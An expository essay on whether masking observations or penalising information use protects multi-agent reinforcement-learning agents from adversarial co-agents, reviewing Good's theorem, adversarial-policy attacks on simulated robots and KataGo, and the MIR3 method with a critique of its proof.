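# Limiting what an agent observes or uses as a defence against unreliable and adversarial co-agents

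## What it means to limit an agent's information, and why it could help

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers act in one environment, and how well each does depends partly on the others. The agents may be warehouse robots, programs in a video game, language models sharing a task, or a buyer and a seller. An agent usually does better by watching the others. For example, a robot that sees its teammate heading for the left-hand door can take the right-hand one. But responding to the others also gives them some control over what the agent does. If the robot goes right whenever its teammate goes left, anyone who controls the teammate can make the robot go right by sending the teammate left.

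One proposed defence against unreliable or adversarial co-agents is to limit what an agent observes, or how much it reacts to what it observes. Versions of this idea appear in reinforcement learning, economics and game theory, though they seem to conflict with a well-known theorem that free information never hurts a rational agent. Whether the defence works depends on which information is limited and on who the other agents are.

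### Policies, co-agents and attackers

At each step an agent receives an observation and takes an action. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy, written π(a|h), gives the probability of each action a for each history h. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its probabilities towards actions that earned more. A co-agent is any other agent in the same environment, whether teammate, opponent or trading partner.

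A co-agent is unreliable if it errs or fails unintentionally, and adversarial if it chooses its behaviour to lower the agent's payoff. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) covers both in one model of a cooperative team, where a robot may lose control through a hardware or software fault or be taken over by an attacker. Each member either keeps its own policy or switches to one that minimises the team's reward, and the intact members do not know which teammates have switched. A team of N agents can therefore be divided into intact and hostile members in 2^N ways, and for a team of ten, 1,023 of these include at least one hostile member. Limiting information is appealing largely because training against every such combination takes a lot of computation, while training agents to respond less to their teammates in general might protect against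 all of them at once.

An agent needs to plan differently for unreliable co-agents than for adversarial ones. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that plans ahead by taking the average payoff over what an indifferent environment might do, the minimum over what an adversary might do, and the maximum over what a friendly environment might do. A teammate that fails at random in 5% of moments does damage in roughly 5% of moments, but an adversary that can fail equally often chooses the moments when failure does the most harm.

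Exploitability measures how much a policy loses against the co-agent best suited to beat it:

exploitability(π) = payoff of π with its usual co-agents − payoff of π with the worst co-agent

In competitive games, the first term is normally the payoff at equilibrium, where equilibrium means a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium payoff is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who picks each move with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0, since no opponent can do better than break even. A policy with low exploitability can still be useless, as with a robot that never moves and so may be impossible to exploit. Exploitability should therefore be read alongside benign performance, which is what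 the policy earns when every co-agent behaves as it did in training.

Researchers can't compute the worst co-agent exactly in a large environment, so they train one. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) gives the standard method for two-player games. The method freezes the victim's policy and treats it as part of the environment, so training the attacker becomes an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The attacker sees the victim's actions but not the victim's internal workings. Because the trained attacker may miss the best attack, the damage it does is only a lower bound on exploitability.

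An attack's success depends heavily on which victim the attacker trained against. An adaptive attack is one that researchers train or design against the defended policy itself. An attack trained against an earlier, undefended version can fail simply because it is out of date. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its attacker, the victim learned to withstand that attacker, but repeating the same attack training produced a new attacker that beat it.

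### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an action A that takes each value a with probability p(a), it is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

and the unit is the bit. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability has an action entropy of 1 bit. If it goes left 90% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it always goes left, to 0.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

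D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a)/q(a)]

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With p = (90%, 10%) and q = (50%, 50%), it is 0.53 bits. Swapping p and q gives 0.74 bits, so unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the order.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the history reduces uncertainty about the action:

I(H;A) = H(A) − H(A|H)

In this formula, H stands for entropy when it comes before a bracket and for the history when it is inside one. The last term is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the history is known. Suppose a light shows red or green equally often, and an agent goes left 90% of the time on red and right 90% of the time on green. Overall it goes left half the time, so H(A) = 1 bit. Given the colour of the light, 0.47 bits remain. The agent therefore uses 0.53 bits of what it sees.

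The mutual information equals the KL divergence just computed because mutual information is the average KL divergence between what the agent does after a particular history and what it does overall. Penalising mutual information, known as an information penalty, therefore pushes the agent towards its overall behaviour, whatever the history. The agent maximises reward − λ·I(H;A), where λ is the penalty per bit.

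A deterministic policy can have a large information penalty even though its actions involve no randomness. Because the history fixes the action, H(A|H) is zero and I(H;A) = H(A), so the penalty depends on how varied the agent's actions are. For example, a robot that reads a clock and cycles through four moves in a fixed order uses 2 bits, with action frequencies pooled over the whole episode, even if it ignores every other agent. A robot that always copies a teammate's choice between left and right uses at most 1 bit. A deterministic agent can reduce its penalty only by repeating the same few actions more often, whereas an agent that is allowed to randomise can also add noise to its actions.

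Using little information does not by itself make an agent safe. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock and a player who chooses at random both use zero bits of history, but the first is the most exploitable a player can be and the second is the least.

### Five kinds of limit

Researchers restrict what an agent observes or uses in at least five ways. They often describe all of these as "using less information", although the effects differ.

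Masking removes a part of the observation chosen by the designer. Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position with a typical starting value, so the victim always saw its opponent as if it were still standing where it began. The co-agent can then no longer influence the agent's action through the masked channel, but other channels stay open. For example, a robot that cannot see its opponent can still feel a shove.

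An information penalty lets the agent observe everything but penalises it for using that information. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes the policy as a communication channel that takes in the state of the world and outputs an action. The agent maximises reward subject to a ceiling C on the mutual information between state and action, and a penalty per bit achieves the same thing as the ceiling. To stay under the ceiling, the agent must discard information that has little effect on reward. The designer sets only how much information the agent can use, while what it discards depends on the training reward. Economists use the same model, called rational inattention, for a person who cannot attend to everything.

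Message filtering lets only some incoming messages influence a decision. An agent might read messages from three of its ten teammates at each step, chosen at random, by a fixed rule, or by a learned score of how relevant each message looks. If the filter judges messages by their content, an attacker can write messages that pass it, a weakness that masking doesn't have.

A pull towards a reference policy penalises the KL divergence of the agent's policy from a given distribution over actions. If the reference is uniform, this amounts to a bonus for randomness. Leibfried and Grau-Moya relate this method to the information penalty. If the reference is the same in every state and is chosen to minimise the average divergence, it equals the agent's own overall action frequencies, and the penalty is exactly the mutual information. Any other state-independent reference gives a penalty at least as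 large, so an agent that stays within half a bit of such a reference on average uses at most half a bit of information from its observations. This guarantee does not hold if the reference itself responds to observations, as a policy copied from human players would. The agent can then match the reference without penalty and react to its co-agents exactly as much as the humans did.

Limits on memory and on randomness have less in common with the other four. An agent with a short memory cannot react to the distant past, but it can still react fully to the last message it received. A shortage of randomness may well make an agent easier to exploit, because its behaviour becomes predictable. Ortega and colleagues give the example of an agent that has too many options to examine, so it goes through them one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. If it always searches in the same order,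 an adversary can arrange the options to suit itself. Drawing the options at random prevents this.

### Why an ideal agent never gains by knowing less

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that seems to rule out any benefit from limiting an agent's information. He showed that if an agent must choose among several acts and can first make an observation without giving anything up, observing first is always at least as good, in expectation, as choosing straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the argument and its history. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Leonard Savage had one in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related result in 1931.

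The proof uses the fact that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. Let f(j,k) be the contribution to expected payoff from choosing act j when the observation is k, weighted by the probability of k. An agent that does not look must pick one act for all outcomes, so it gets the maximum over j of Σₖ f(j,k). An agent that looks can pick a different act for each outcome, so it gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k). For example, suppose an agent must guess the result of a fair coin toss, and a sensor is right 90% of the time. When the sensor reads heads, which happens half the time, guessing heads contributes 0.45 and guessing tails 0.05; when it reads tails, the figures swap. The agent that looks gets 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The agent that does not look gets 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 whichever side it guesses. If the sensor were worthless, the two would tie, because an agent that looks can always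 ignore what it sees.

The theorem is about gathering information, but according to Torsell, Good argued that it also covers using information an agent already has, which is what an information penalty restricts. Consulting one's own records is itself an observation, so the proof applies as long as doing so takes practically no resources. It therefore seems that neither masking nor a penalty can improve an ideal agent's expected payoff.

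There are three ways out, and each drops one of the conditions of the proof.

First, the agent may have learned imperfectly. Good's expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, and the proof does not require them to be correct. Hosiasson's paper shows that when a bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of events, better information brings actual gains that are at least as large. Without that match, it only raises the gains the bettor expects. A trained policy loses the match as soon as its co-agents stop behaving as they did in training. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* describes the typical failure, in which robots trained in simulation with teammates that always cooperate well come to rely on them too much. Although the robots could ignore a bad signal, their training has not taught them to, so a real teammate that malfunctions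 disrupts the others' behaviour too.

Acting on information also reveals it. No one is watching Good's agent, but a trader who buys only when she knows the price will rise shows every observer what she knows. She may do better over many rounds by using her knowledge sparingly.

Finally, others may react to the knowledge that the agent has the information, or even to the expectation that it will. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a short philosophical essay, constructs a bare case of this. An agent will take either a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she did not, leaving the other box empty each time. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it does not look, it takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If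 it does look, it concludes that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which by its earlier reckoning is worth only 50 cents. The weather is irrelevant throughout. (The calculation assumes causal decision theory, on which looking cannot change what is already in the boxes.)

More ordinary games have the same feature. Where moving first is an advantage, a second mover loses by seeing the first move, as Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) note in *Value of information in noncooperative games*. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such comparisons are between the equilibria of two different games, and that once both situations belong to one larger game, a player cannot end up worse off when only that player's information improves. I think his objection matters for defence, because if the harm comes from what others believe about the agent,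 quietly ignoring the information does not remove it. The others have to know that the agent lacks the information or cannot use it.

### A message and a sensor

The following example is invented and small enough to work out exactly. It concerns the first way out, imperfect learning, which most defences in reinforcement learning rely on.

An agent must guess the outcome of a fair coin flip. Its own sensor is right 90% of the time, and the message it receives from a peer is always right during training. After training, the policy is frozen, and an attacker takes over the peer and inverts every message.

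A policy that follows the message scores 100% in training and 0% under attack, while one that follows the sensor scores 90% in both. Both policies are deterministic and name heads and tails equally often, so each uses exactly 1 bit of information. Mutual information therefore does not distinguish the vulnerable policy from the immune one.

A ceiling of half a bit forces the agent to add noise to its use of the message or the sensor. The message is the better guide in training, so the best policy under the ceiling still follows it, but departs from it at random some fraction ε of the time. This policy uses 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε, and this equals one half when ε is about 11%. The policy therefore scores 89% in training and 11% under attack. Following the sensor with the same noise would score 81% in both cases, but training favours the message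 because following it scores higher there. The ceiling lowers the training score by 11 points and raises the score under attack by 11, because random departures move any policy's score towards 50%. Limiting the total number of bits does not make the agent choose the trustworthy source. Masking the message makes it rely on the sensor, which restores the 90% score under attack but lowers the training score by 10 points.

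Experience of failure does change which source the agent relies on. Suppose the message is wrong in training with probability p, independently of the sensor's errors, which occur with probability 0.1. When the message and sensor agree, the agent should follow them. When they disagree, it should follow the one that is wrong less often, which is the message if p is below 0.1 and the sensor if p is above 0.1. If p is exactly 0.1, a disagreement is uninformative. A ceiling on bits doesn't change this threshold, but it does change how strongly the agent favours one source over the other.

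| How often the message is wrong in training | No ceiling: training / under attack | Half a bit: training / under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% / 0% | 89% / 11% |
| 5% | 95% / 0% | 86% / 28% |
| 20% | 90% / 90% | 82% / 67% |

An information penalty helps most in the middle row. With occasional failures in training, a disagreement between the two sources is weak evidence, and an agent with a ceiling on its information cuts its use of weak evidence first. It follows the message in only about 70% of disagreements, whereas an agent without a ceiling would follow it every time. Under attack the sources disagree nine times in ten, so following the message less often gains 28 points, well beyond what blind noise would give. In the last row, the same behaviour does harm. The agent without a ceiling has learned to trust its sensor completely, so the inverted messages no longer affect it, while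 the agent limited to half a bit still sometimes follows the message over the sensor and loses 23 points.

Pulling the agent towards a reference policy can do better than either, provided that the reference reflects the right judgment about whom to trust. In the earlier example, where the message never fails in training, we can keep the penalty weight that produced the half-bit policy but penalise the agent for departing from a reference that follows the sensor nine times in ten. The agent then scores 94% in training and 48% under attack, compared with 89% and 11% under the information penalty. It improves because the designer knew that the sensor was the safer source and built that knowledge into the reference. Masking requires the same knowledge but is a cruder way to apply it.

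## Simulated robots that cannot see their opponent

The best-known evidence for masking comes from You Shall Not Pass, a game between two simulated humanoid robots, a runner and a blocker. The runner wins if it crosses a finish line, and otherwise the blocker wins. Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

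Gleave and colleagues took a runner and a blocker that another research group had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by competing against earlier versions of each other. The two were closely matched, with the blocker winning 47% of games. They then froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner. The new blocker was rewarded for winning by any means. It learned to drop to the ground and lie in a contorted position without ever standing up, and the runner falls over without the two touching. The new blocker wins 86% of games.

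To test whether seeing the adversary made the runner fall, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner by fixing the opponent position it observed at a typical starting value. The masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. But the normal blocker won 78% of games against the masked runner, up from 47% against the unmasked runner, presumably because the masked runner could not see the blocker to dodge it.

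The mask therefore raises the runner's win rate by 85 percentage points against the adversary and lowers it by 31 points against a normal blocker. For a runner that met both kinds of blocker, the mask would raise the average win rate only if the adversary appeared in more than about 27% of games.

These results form a cycle, so the players cannot be put in a single ranking. The adversary usually beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, and the masked runner almost always beats the adversary. Game theorists call a game with such a cycle non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Self-play works best in games without cycles, where an agent that beats its latest opponent is likely to beat weaker ones too. *Defending against adversarial policies*, an internship report from the Center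 for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes more cycles in the same game among a larger set of runners and blockers. Those cycles were weak, meaning that at least one of the players won only slightly more than half its games.

### Why the runner falls

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner loses to an opponent lying on the ground. Gleave and colleagues tested two other unfamiliar opponents, one that moved at random and one that went limp, and each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass.

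The researchers also recorded the victims' neural network activations, which are the numbers a network computes between observation and action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations were when the victim faced other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations, but the random opponent's were only slightly more probable, and the random opponent hardly ever wins at You Shall Not Pass. The activations show that the adversary puts the victim in situations unfamiliar to its network, and the adversary's training has found the particular postures that make the runner fall.

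In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained stronger adversaries for the same games, and also tested each blocker without its view of the runner. The normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, because it has to see the runner to get in its way. The win rate of an adversary trained with Gleave's method fell only from 56% to 48%. This adversary hardly needs to respond to the runner, which further suggests that it wins mainly through the postures it displays.

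It is less clear why a network would learn to depend on its opponent's posture. The runner's inputs are not labelled to show which describe its own body and which describe its opponent's. *Defending against adversarial policies* conjectures that if the two bodies moved in related ways during training, the runner may have learned to use its opponent's posture to keep its own balance.

Networks can also retain useless inputs. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied a robot that worked near a human whose position had no bearing on its task. The robot's network still gave weight to that position, and an adversary controlling the human could exploit it. An ideal agent of the kind in Good's theorem would have ignored the input. Masking it would not have hurt the robot's performance. Training the robot alongside a human who wandered in random directions also eliminated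 the adversarial effect, although the network still had not learned to ignore the human. Broad experience of how a co-agent can move may therefore protect an agent without limiting what it sees, at least when the possible movements are few enough to cover in training.

### Whether a larger view is a larger risk

Gleave and colleagues hypothesised more generally that a victim becomes easier to attack as the adversary controls more of the numbers in the victim's observation. They compared two versions of sumo wrestling. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where the robots have four-legged bodies. The adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants.

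The comparison covers only two robots, and they differ in more than their number of inputs. A two-legged humanoid falls over much more easily than a four-legged robot. In Sumo Humans, the adversary would lose if it lay down, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The other two lost 62% and 45% of games, which is less often than they lost to ordinary opponents.

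Draws also complicate the comparison. Under the original rules of both sumo games, the game was a draw if a robot fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so that an adversary could win without contact. That change helps an attacker most when the victim's body topples easily. Bui and colleagues observed that in Sumo Ants a victim can often secure a draw by jumping to the ground. Their adversaries won only 2% or 3% of games there, but the victim won only about 20%, compared with 44% against a normal opponent. The victim therefore looks safe if only the adversary's wins count, but not if the victim is supposed to win.

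A cleaner test would keep the bodies and rules the same and vary only how many of the opponent's joints the victim can see. If the hypothesis is right, newly trained adversaries should win less often the fewer joints the victim can see.

### The missing attack on the masked runner

The masked runner's 99% win rate is weaker evidence for masking than it looks, because the adversary had trained against the sighted runner and relied entirely on showing it something harmful. A runner that could not see the adversary faced only a robot lying on the floor. An adaptive attack would train a new adversary against the masked runner, but no published study appears to have done this. Gleave and colleagues reused their original adversary, as did an undated independent replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Bui and colleagues blinded the attackers and left the victims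 sighted.

Even without that experiment, the existing results show that the masked runner can win at most 22% of games against its worst opponent, because an attacker could copy the normal blocker, which already wins 78% of games against it. The equivalent limit for the sighted runner is 14%. Masking therefore improves the runner's win rate by 8 points against the worst known opponent for each, but a newly trained adversary could narrow or reverse that gap.

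A new adversary would probably attack through touch, since the masked runner can still trip and cannot see what lies in its path. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* similarly notes that an adversary can exploit an unfair game even when it has little influence on the victim's decisions. Masking removes one way to influence the runner's decisions, but it doesn't make the contest easier for a blind robot.

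The experiment may also overstate how much masking harms the runner's performance, because the runner had learned to run while able to see its opponent and the researchers then masked it without further training. A runner trained blind from the start might learn to lift its feet higher or take a less predictable route, and so lose less often to a normal blocker. It might also resist a new adversary better.

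The effect of masking also depends on the value that replaces the opponent's position. In the replication, the masked runner again won more than 99% of games against the adversary, while its win rate against the normal blocker fell from about half to between a fifth and a quarter. But in the other three games, masking generally made the victims worse, even against adversaries. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out, one of the three victims won 33% of games against its adversary when it could see and 2% when masked. According to the replication, this happened because these games record the opponent's position relative to the victim, so a constant value describes an opponent that moves with the victim and stays the same distance away. The replication says the original experiment adjusted the value as the victim moved, so that the imaginary opponent stood still. In that experiment, Gleave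 and colleagues reported that masking also helped the victims similarly in their other games. A network trained with sight apparently needs a plausible substitute for the observations it has lost, and a poorly chosen constant can harm it as much as an adversary can.

### Training against the adversary instead

Gleave and colleagues also tried a defence that does not limit what the runner sees. They fine-tuned the runner by continuing its training against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% or 87% (the paper gives both figures) to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. Another, trained against either opponent at random, kept most of that skill and lost 57% of games to the normal blocker.

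The researchers then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had. No one has trained new adversaries against the masked runner.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Original adversary wins | New adversary trained against this runner wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 47% | 86% | (the original adversary) |
| Masked | 78% | 1% | Not tested |
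| Fine-tuned against both blockers | 57% | About 10% | At least as often as the original did |

Fine-tuning would have looked like a good defence with a modest drawback if the experiment had ended with the original adversary. The masked runner did better against that adversary, but no one has tested it against the attack that defeated fine-tuning.

The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had won without touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning protects against confusion, and that more rounds of it might protect against a wider range of attacks. *Defending against adversarial policies* tested that suggestion by alternately training the runner and its adversaries many times. The adversaries developed new behaviours, including doing the splits and dropping rapidly onto their backs. Some won by tripping the runner,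 but others still won without contact, so repeated training had not eliminated confusion as a method of attack. With a single adversary and the normal blocker, the results stabilised. With five adversaries and the normal blocker, the runner generally lost, perhaps because its network was the same size as each adversary's but had to handle six different opponents.

### What adaptive attacks did to defences in Go

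Experiments on the board game Go use much stronger victims and cover a longer series of attacks and defences. They do not test masking, because both players see the whole board and no one has tried to defend a Go program by hiding part of it. But they do show how well a program that wins every game against one adversary holds up against others.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defence.

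When they repeated the attack against the defended program, they found a different weakness. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won all 1,048 games when the defended program played without search, and 95.7% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than the best humans. It also won 97.3% of games against KataGo without the rule, so the rule had not created the weakness. The adversary plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

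The Go case is the closest parallel to the masked runner. In both cases, the designers looked at how an adversary won and blocked that method, and the adversary then lost almost every game. In Go, the researchers later trained another adversary and found that the defence worked only against the method they already knew about.

KataGo's developers next added positions with such rings to its training games. The ring-capturing adversary dropped to 0 wins in 50 games against one of the resulting networks. After further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

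Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time with newly trained adversaries:

- KataGo's developers continued to train it on ring positions, including some from the researchers' own attacks. An adversary still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% as much computation as the defender.
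- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. An adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move.

All the defences still increased the computation needed for an attack. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding one. A test against an old adversary is therefore particularly uninformative, because even a poor defence can pass it.

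More recent experiments had similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests attacks made through neutral agents in games with more than two parties, including maps from the video game StarCraft II. Retraining the victims against these agents did not protect them well. The paper also discusses PATROL, a defence based on a game-theoretic model of one attacker and one defender. According to the paper, PATROL works with a single victim and a single adversary if the defender knows about the attacker in advance, but fails when the attackers retrain and their numbers change.

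*When Actions Disappear* (2026) considers a different kind of adversary, one that can remove some of the victim's available actions during a game. One victim used neural fictitious self-play, which tracks the agent's average strategy so that it doesn't overreact to its latest opponent. This victim resisted at first, with a reward of −0.5 after five rounds of adversary training, but its reward had fallen to −1.9 after 25 rounds. An evaluation that stopped after five rounds would have greatly overstated its resistance.

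## A penalty on information use in StarCraft teams and robot swarms

A designer who masks part of an observation must know in advance which part is dangerous. That is hard in a team of ten robots, where any robot may fail and each needs to see the others to do its job. An information penalty leaves the whole observation in place, so the designer doesn't have to guess which teammate will fail. But, as in the message-and-sensor example, training reward then determines which information the agent keeps, and a teammate that never failed in training will seem worth relying on.

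### Learning alongside partners that keep changing

Malloy, Sims and colleagues first tried the penalty on single simulated robots in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies* (2020), to make them less sensitive to changes in their surroundings. After training, they altered joint friction, body mass, applied force and gravity by up to 10%. The penalised robots kept more of their performance than robots trained with a bonus for random behaviour, and the difference was clearer for a four-legged walker than for a double pendulum.

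A smaller experiment suggests why. An agent moves along a chain of five states. In each state it picks a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of moving on depends on how close that number is to a hidden one for that state. The researchers redrew the hidden numbers every 50,000 steps, always from the same distribution. Penalised agents scored low just after each change but then improved quickly and overtook the others. Malloy and colleagues conclude that these agents had learned which actions work well on average, which gave them a good starting point each time. Too large a penalty makes an agent either act at random or repeat one action in every state.

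A partner who is still learning also changes an agent's surroundings. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games*, therefore added the penalty to MADDPG, a standard algorithm for training several agents together. In MADDPG, each agent has a policy network that picks its action from its own observations, and a critic network that estimates future reward. The critic sees every agent's actions, but only during training. The new version, capacity-limited MADDPG, lowers the reward from which the critic learns:

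critic's target = reward − β·I(state; action) + γ·(estimated reward from the next step on)

Here β is the price of information, and γ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The researchers compared the two versions in four small two-dimensional worlds, with five training runs each:

- In a communication task, a speaker signals to a listener which of three places to go to. Penalised pairs earned more by the end of training, and with β = 0.001 their results also varied less between runs.
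- In a navigation task, three agents must cover three targets between them. With the same β, they learned quickly and consistently.
- In a pushing contest, one agent tries to reach a target and an adversary tries to push it away. The penalty helped whichever side had it. A penalised adversary lowered its opponent's reward slightly with β = 0.001 and more with β = 0.01.
- In a deception task, two agents must hide from an adversary which of two landmarks is the target. The penalty brought no gain, and β = 0.001 was already enough to lower the reward.

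The deception task was the only one that mixed cooperation with competition, so it is unclear whether that mixture or something else about the task caused the failure.

These experiments measured how well agents learn while their partners are also learning. None of the experiments froze a penalised agent and trained a new opponent to exploit it, so the results do not show whether the penalty lowers exploitability.

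It is also doubtful that the penalty measured mutual information. Malloy and colleagues estimated the overall entropy of an agent's actions by fitting a bell curve to its last 100 actions. They estimated the entropy that remains once the state is known by fitting another bell curve to the batch of stored actions used in the current training step. That batch mixes actions from many states, so the second curve also describes overall behaviour. An agent that copies its partner and one that ignores its partner would receive the same penalty if they took the same actions equally often. The estimate is higher when recent actions are more varied than stored ones, and the gains may have come from discouraging that variety.

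The mutual information of a deterministic policy equals the entropy of its actions, as in the opening section's example of the robot that reads a clock. The paper mistakenly says that it is always zero because the state determines the action.

### MIR3: preparing for attack without an adversary

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, Simin Li and colleagues use the penalty to defend against attack. They call the method MIR3, for "mutual information regularization as robust regularization". An earlier preprint, *MIR2* (2023), gives more detail on the settings and limitations.

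The threat is the one from the opening section, where any subset of the team may turn hostile. At test time, the attacker sees only what its captured agents would see, but it can train against the team's frozen policies. The defenders want to maximise

(reward without an attack) + (reward under the worst attack, averaged over the subsets an attacker might control)

The direct way to do this is max-min training, in which the team learns to maximise its reward while simulated adversaries try to minimise it. Li and colleagues compare MIR3 with four such methods. M3DDPG and ROMAX treat every teammate as an adversary whose actions shift in the most harmful direction. ERNIE also treats all teammates as possible adversaries, and trains the team so that its value estimates change as little as possible under the worst disturbances. ROM-Q trains against one or more adversaries at a time, trying to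 cover the different threats in turn. Li and colleagues argue that the first three methods can make agents too pessimistic to cooperate, and that ROM-Q divides its training among too many threats to prepare the team for any one of them.

MIR3 trains the team only with members that work as intended, and replaces the reward r with r − λ·I(h;a), where I(h;a) is the mutual information between the whole team's histories h and actions a. Li and colleagues compare this to a driver who keeps a safe distance from every car instead of practising a response to each kind of reckless driver.

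They expect the penalty to remove habits of relying on teammates, such as waiting for a teammate to act first, when those habits add little reward. They also expect it to keep each agent close to the actions that work in most situations. In a battle, advancing and shooting are usually useful whatever a teammate does, so an agent that falls back on these actions under attack still does something sensible.

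With MADDPG as the underlying algorithm, each training episode goes as follows:

1. The team acts with its current policies and stores its histories, actions and rewards.
2. A separate network trains on the stored data to predict each agent's action from that agent's history.
3. The algorithm uses these predictions to estimate the mutual information for each agent, and adds up the estimates.
4. It subtracts λ times the total from the reward.
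5. The critics learn from the reduced reward.
6. The policies shift towards actions that the critics rate more highly, as in ordinary MADDPG.

The penalty changes only the reward, so it also works with other learning algorithms, and a team trained with it runs as fast as one trained without it.

Steps 2 and 3 use an estimator called CLUB, which gives an upper bound on mutual information. Let T(a|h) be the probability that the prediction network assigns to action a after history h. The bound is

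I(H;A) ≤ [average of log T(a|h) over real pairs] − [average of log T(a′|h) over shuffled pairs]

where a shuffled pair combines a history with an action taken after some other history. If the history matters, the network predicts real pairs much better than shuffled ones.

The agent from the opening section goes left 90% of the time on a red light and right 90% of the time on a green one. With a perfect prediction network, the first average is −0.47 bits and the second is −1.74, so CLUB gives 1.27 bits, although the agent really uses 0.53. The estimate can also fall below the true value if the network predicts badly. A network that has learned nothing assigns the same probability to every action, which makes the estimate zero. In practice, λ is therefore not the penalty per bit the agent really uses, and researchers have to find a good value by trial. When Li and colleagues replaced CLUB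 with three other estimators on two StarCraft tasks, the team was somewhat less robust but still performed reasonably well.

### What the proof establishes

Li and colleagues describe MIR3 as provably robust. Their argument concerns an objective J with four parts: the reward without an attack, the entropy of the team's actions without an attack, the worst-case reward under attack, and the entropy under attack. The last two are averages over the possible threats. The entropy terms come from control as inference, a framework that treats the choice of actions as a problem of matching probabilities, with better outcomes made exponentially more likely. Under certain assumptions, they derive

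J ≥ (reward without an attack) − λ·I(h;a)

MIR3 maximises the right-hand side. The derivation does not show that doing so tends to raise J, including the part that measures reward under attack. That would follow if the bound were close to J, but each main step of the derivation has a problem.

The proof begins by treating attacker and defender as mirror images. The defender chooses an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, and the attacker with a probability that shrinks at the same rate. Taking logarithms gives

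log(attacker's probability) = −log(defender's probability) + c

Li and colleagues call c a constant and drop it, but c depends on the history. If there are two actions and the defender is indifferent between them, both sides choose each action half the time, and c is −2 bits. If the defender prefers one action by 90% to 10%, the attacker prefers the other by the same margin, and c is about −3.5 bits. So c changes with how strongly the defender prefers one action after a given history, which is part of what the penalty is meant to control.

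This mistake does not reverse the inequality when agents choose from a finite list of actions. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so replacing −log(defender's probability) with log(attacker's probability) can only lower the total. The proof makes a similar replacement for the intact agents, which also lowers the total and moves the bound further from J. With continuous actions, such as motor speeds, the formulas use probability densities, which can exceed 1. Their logarithms can therefore be positive, so neither replacement is guaranteed to lower the total.

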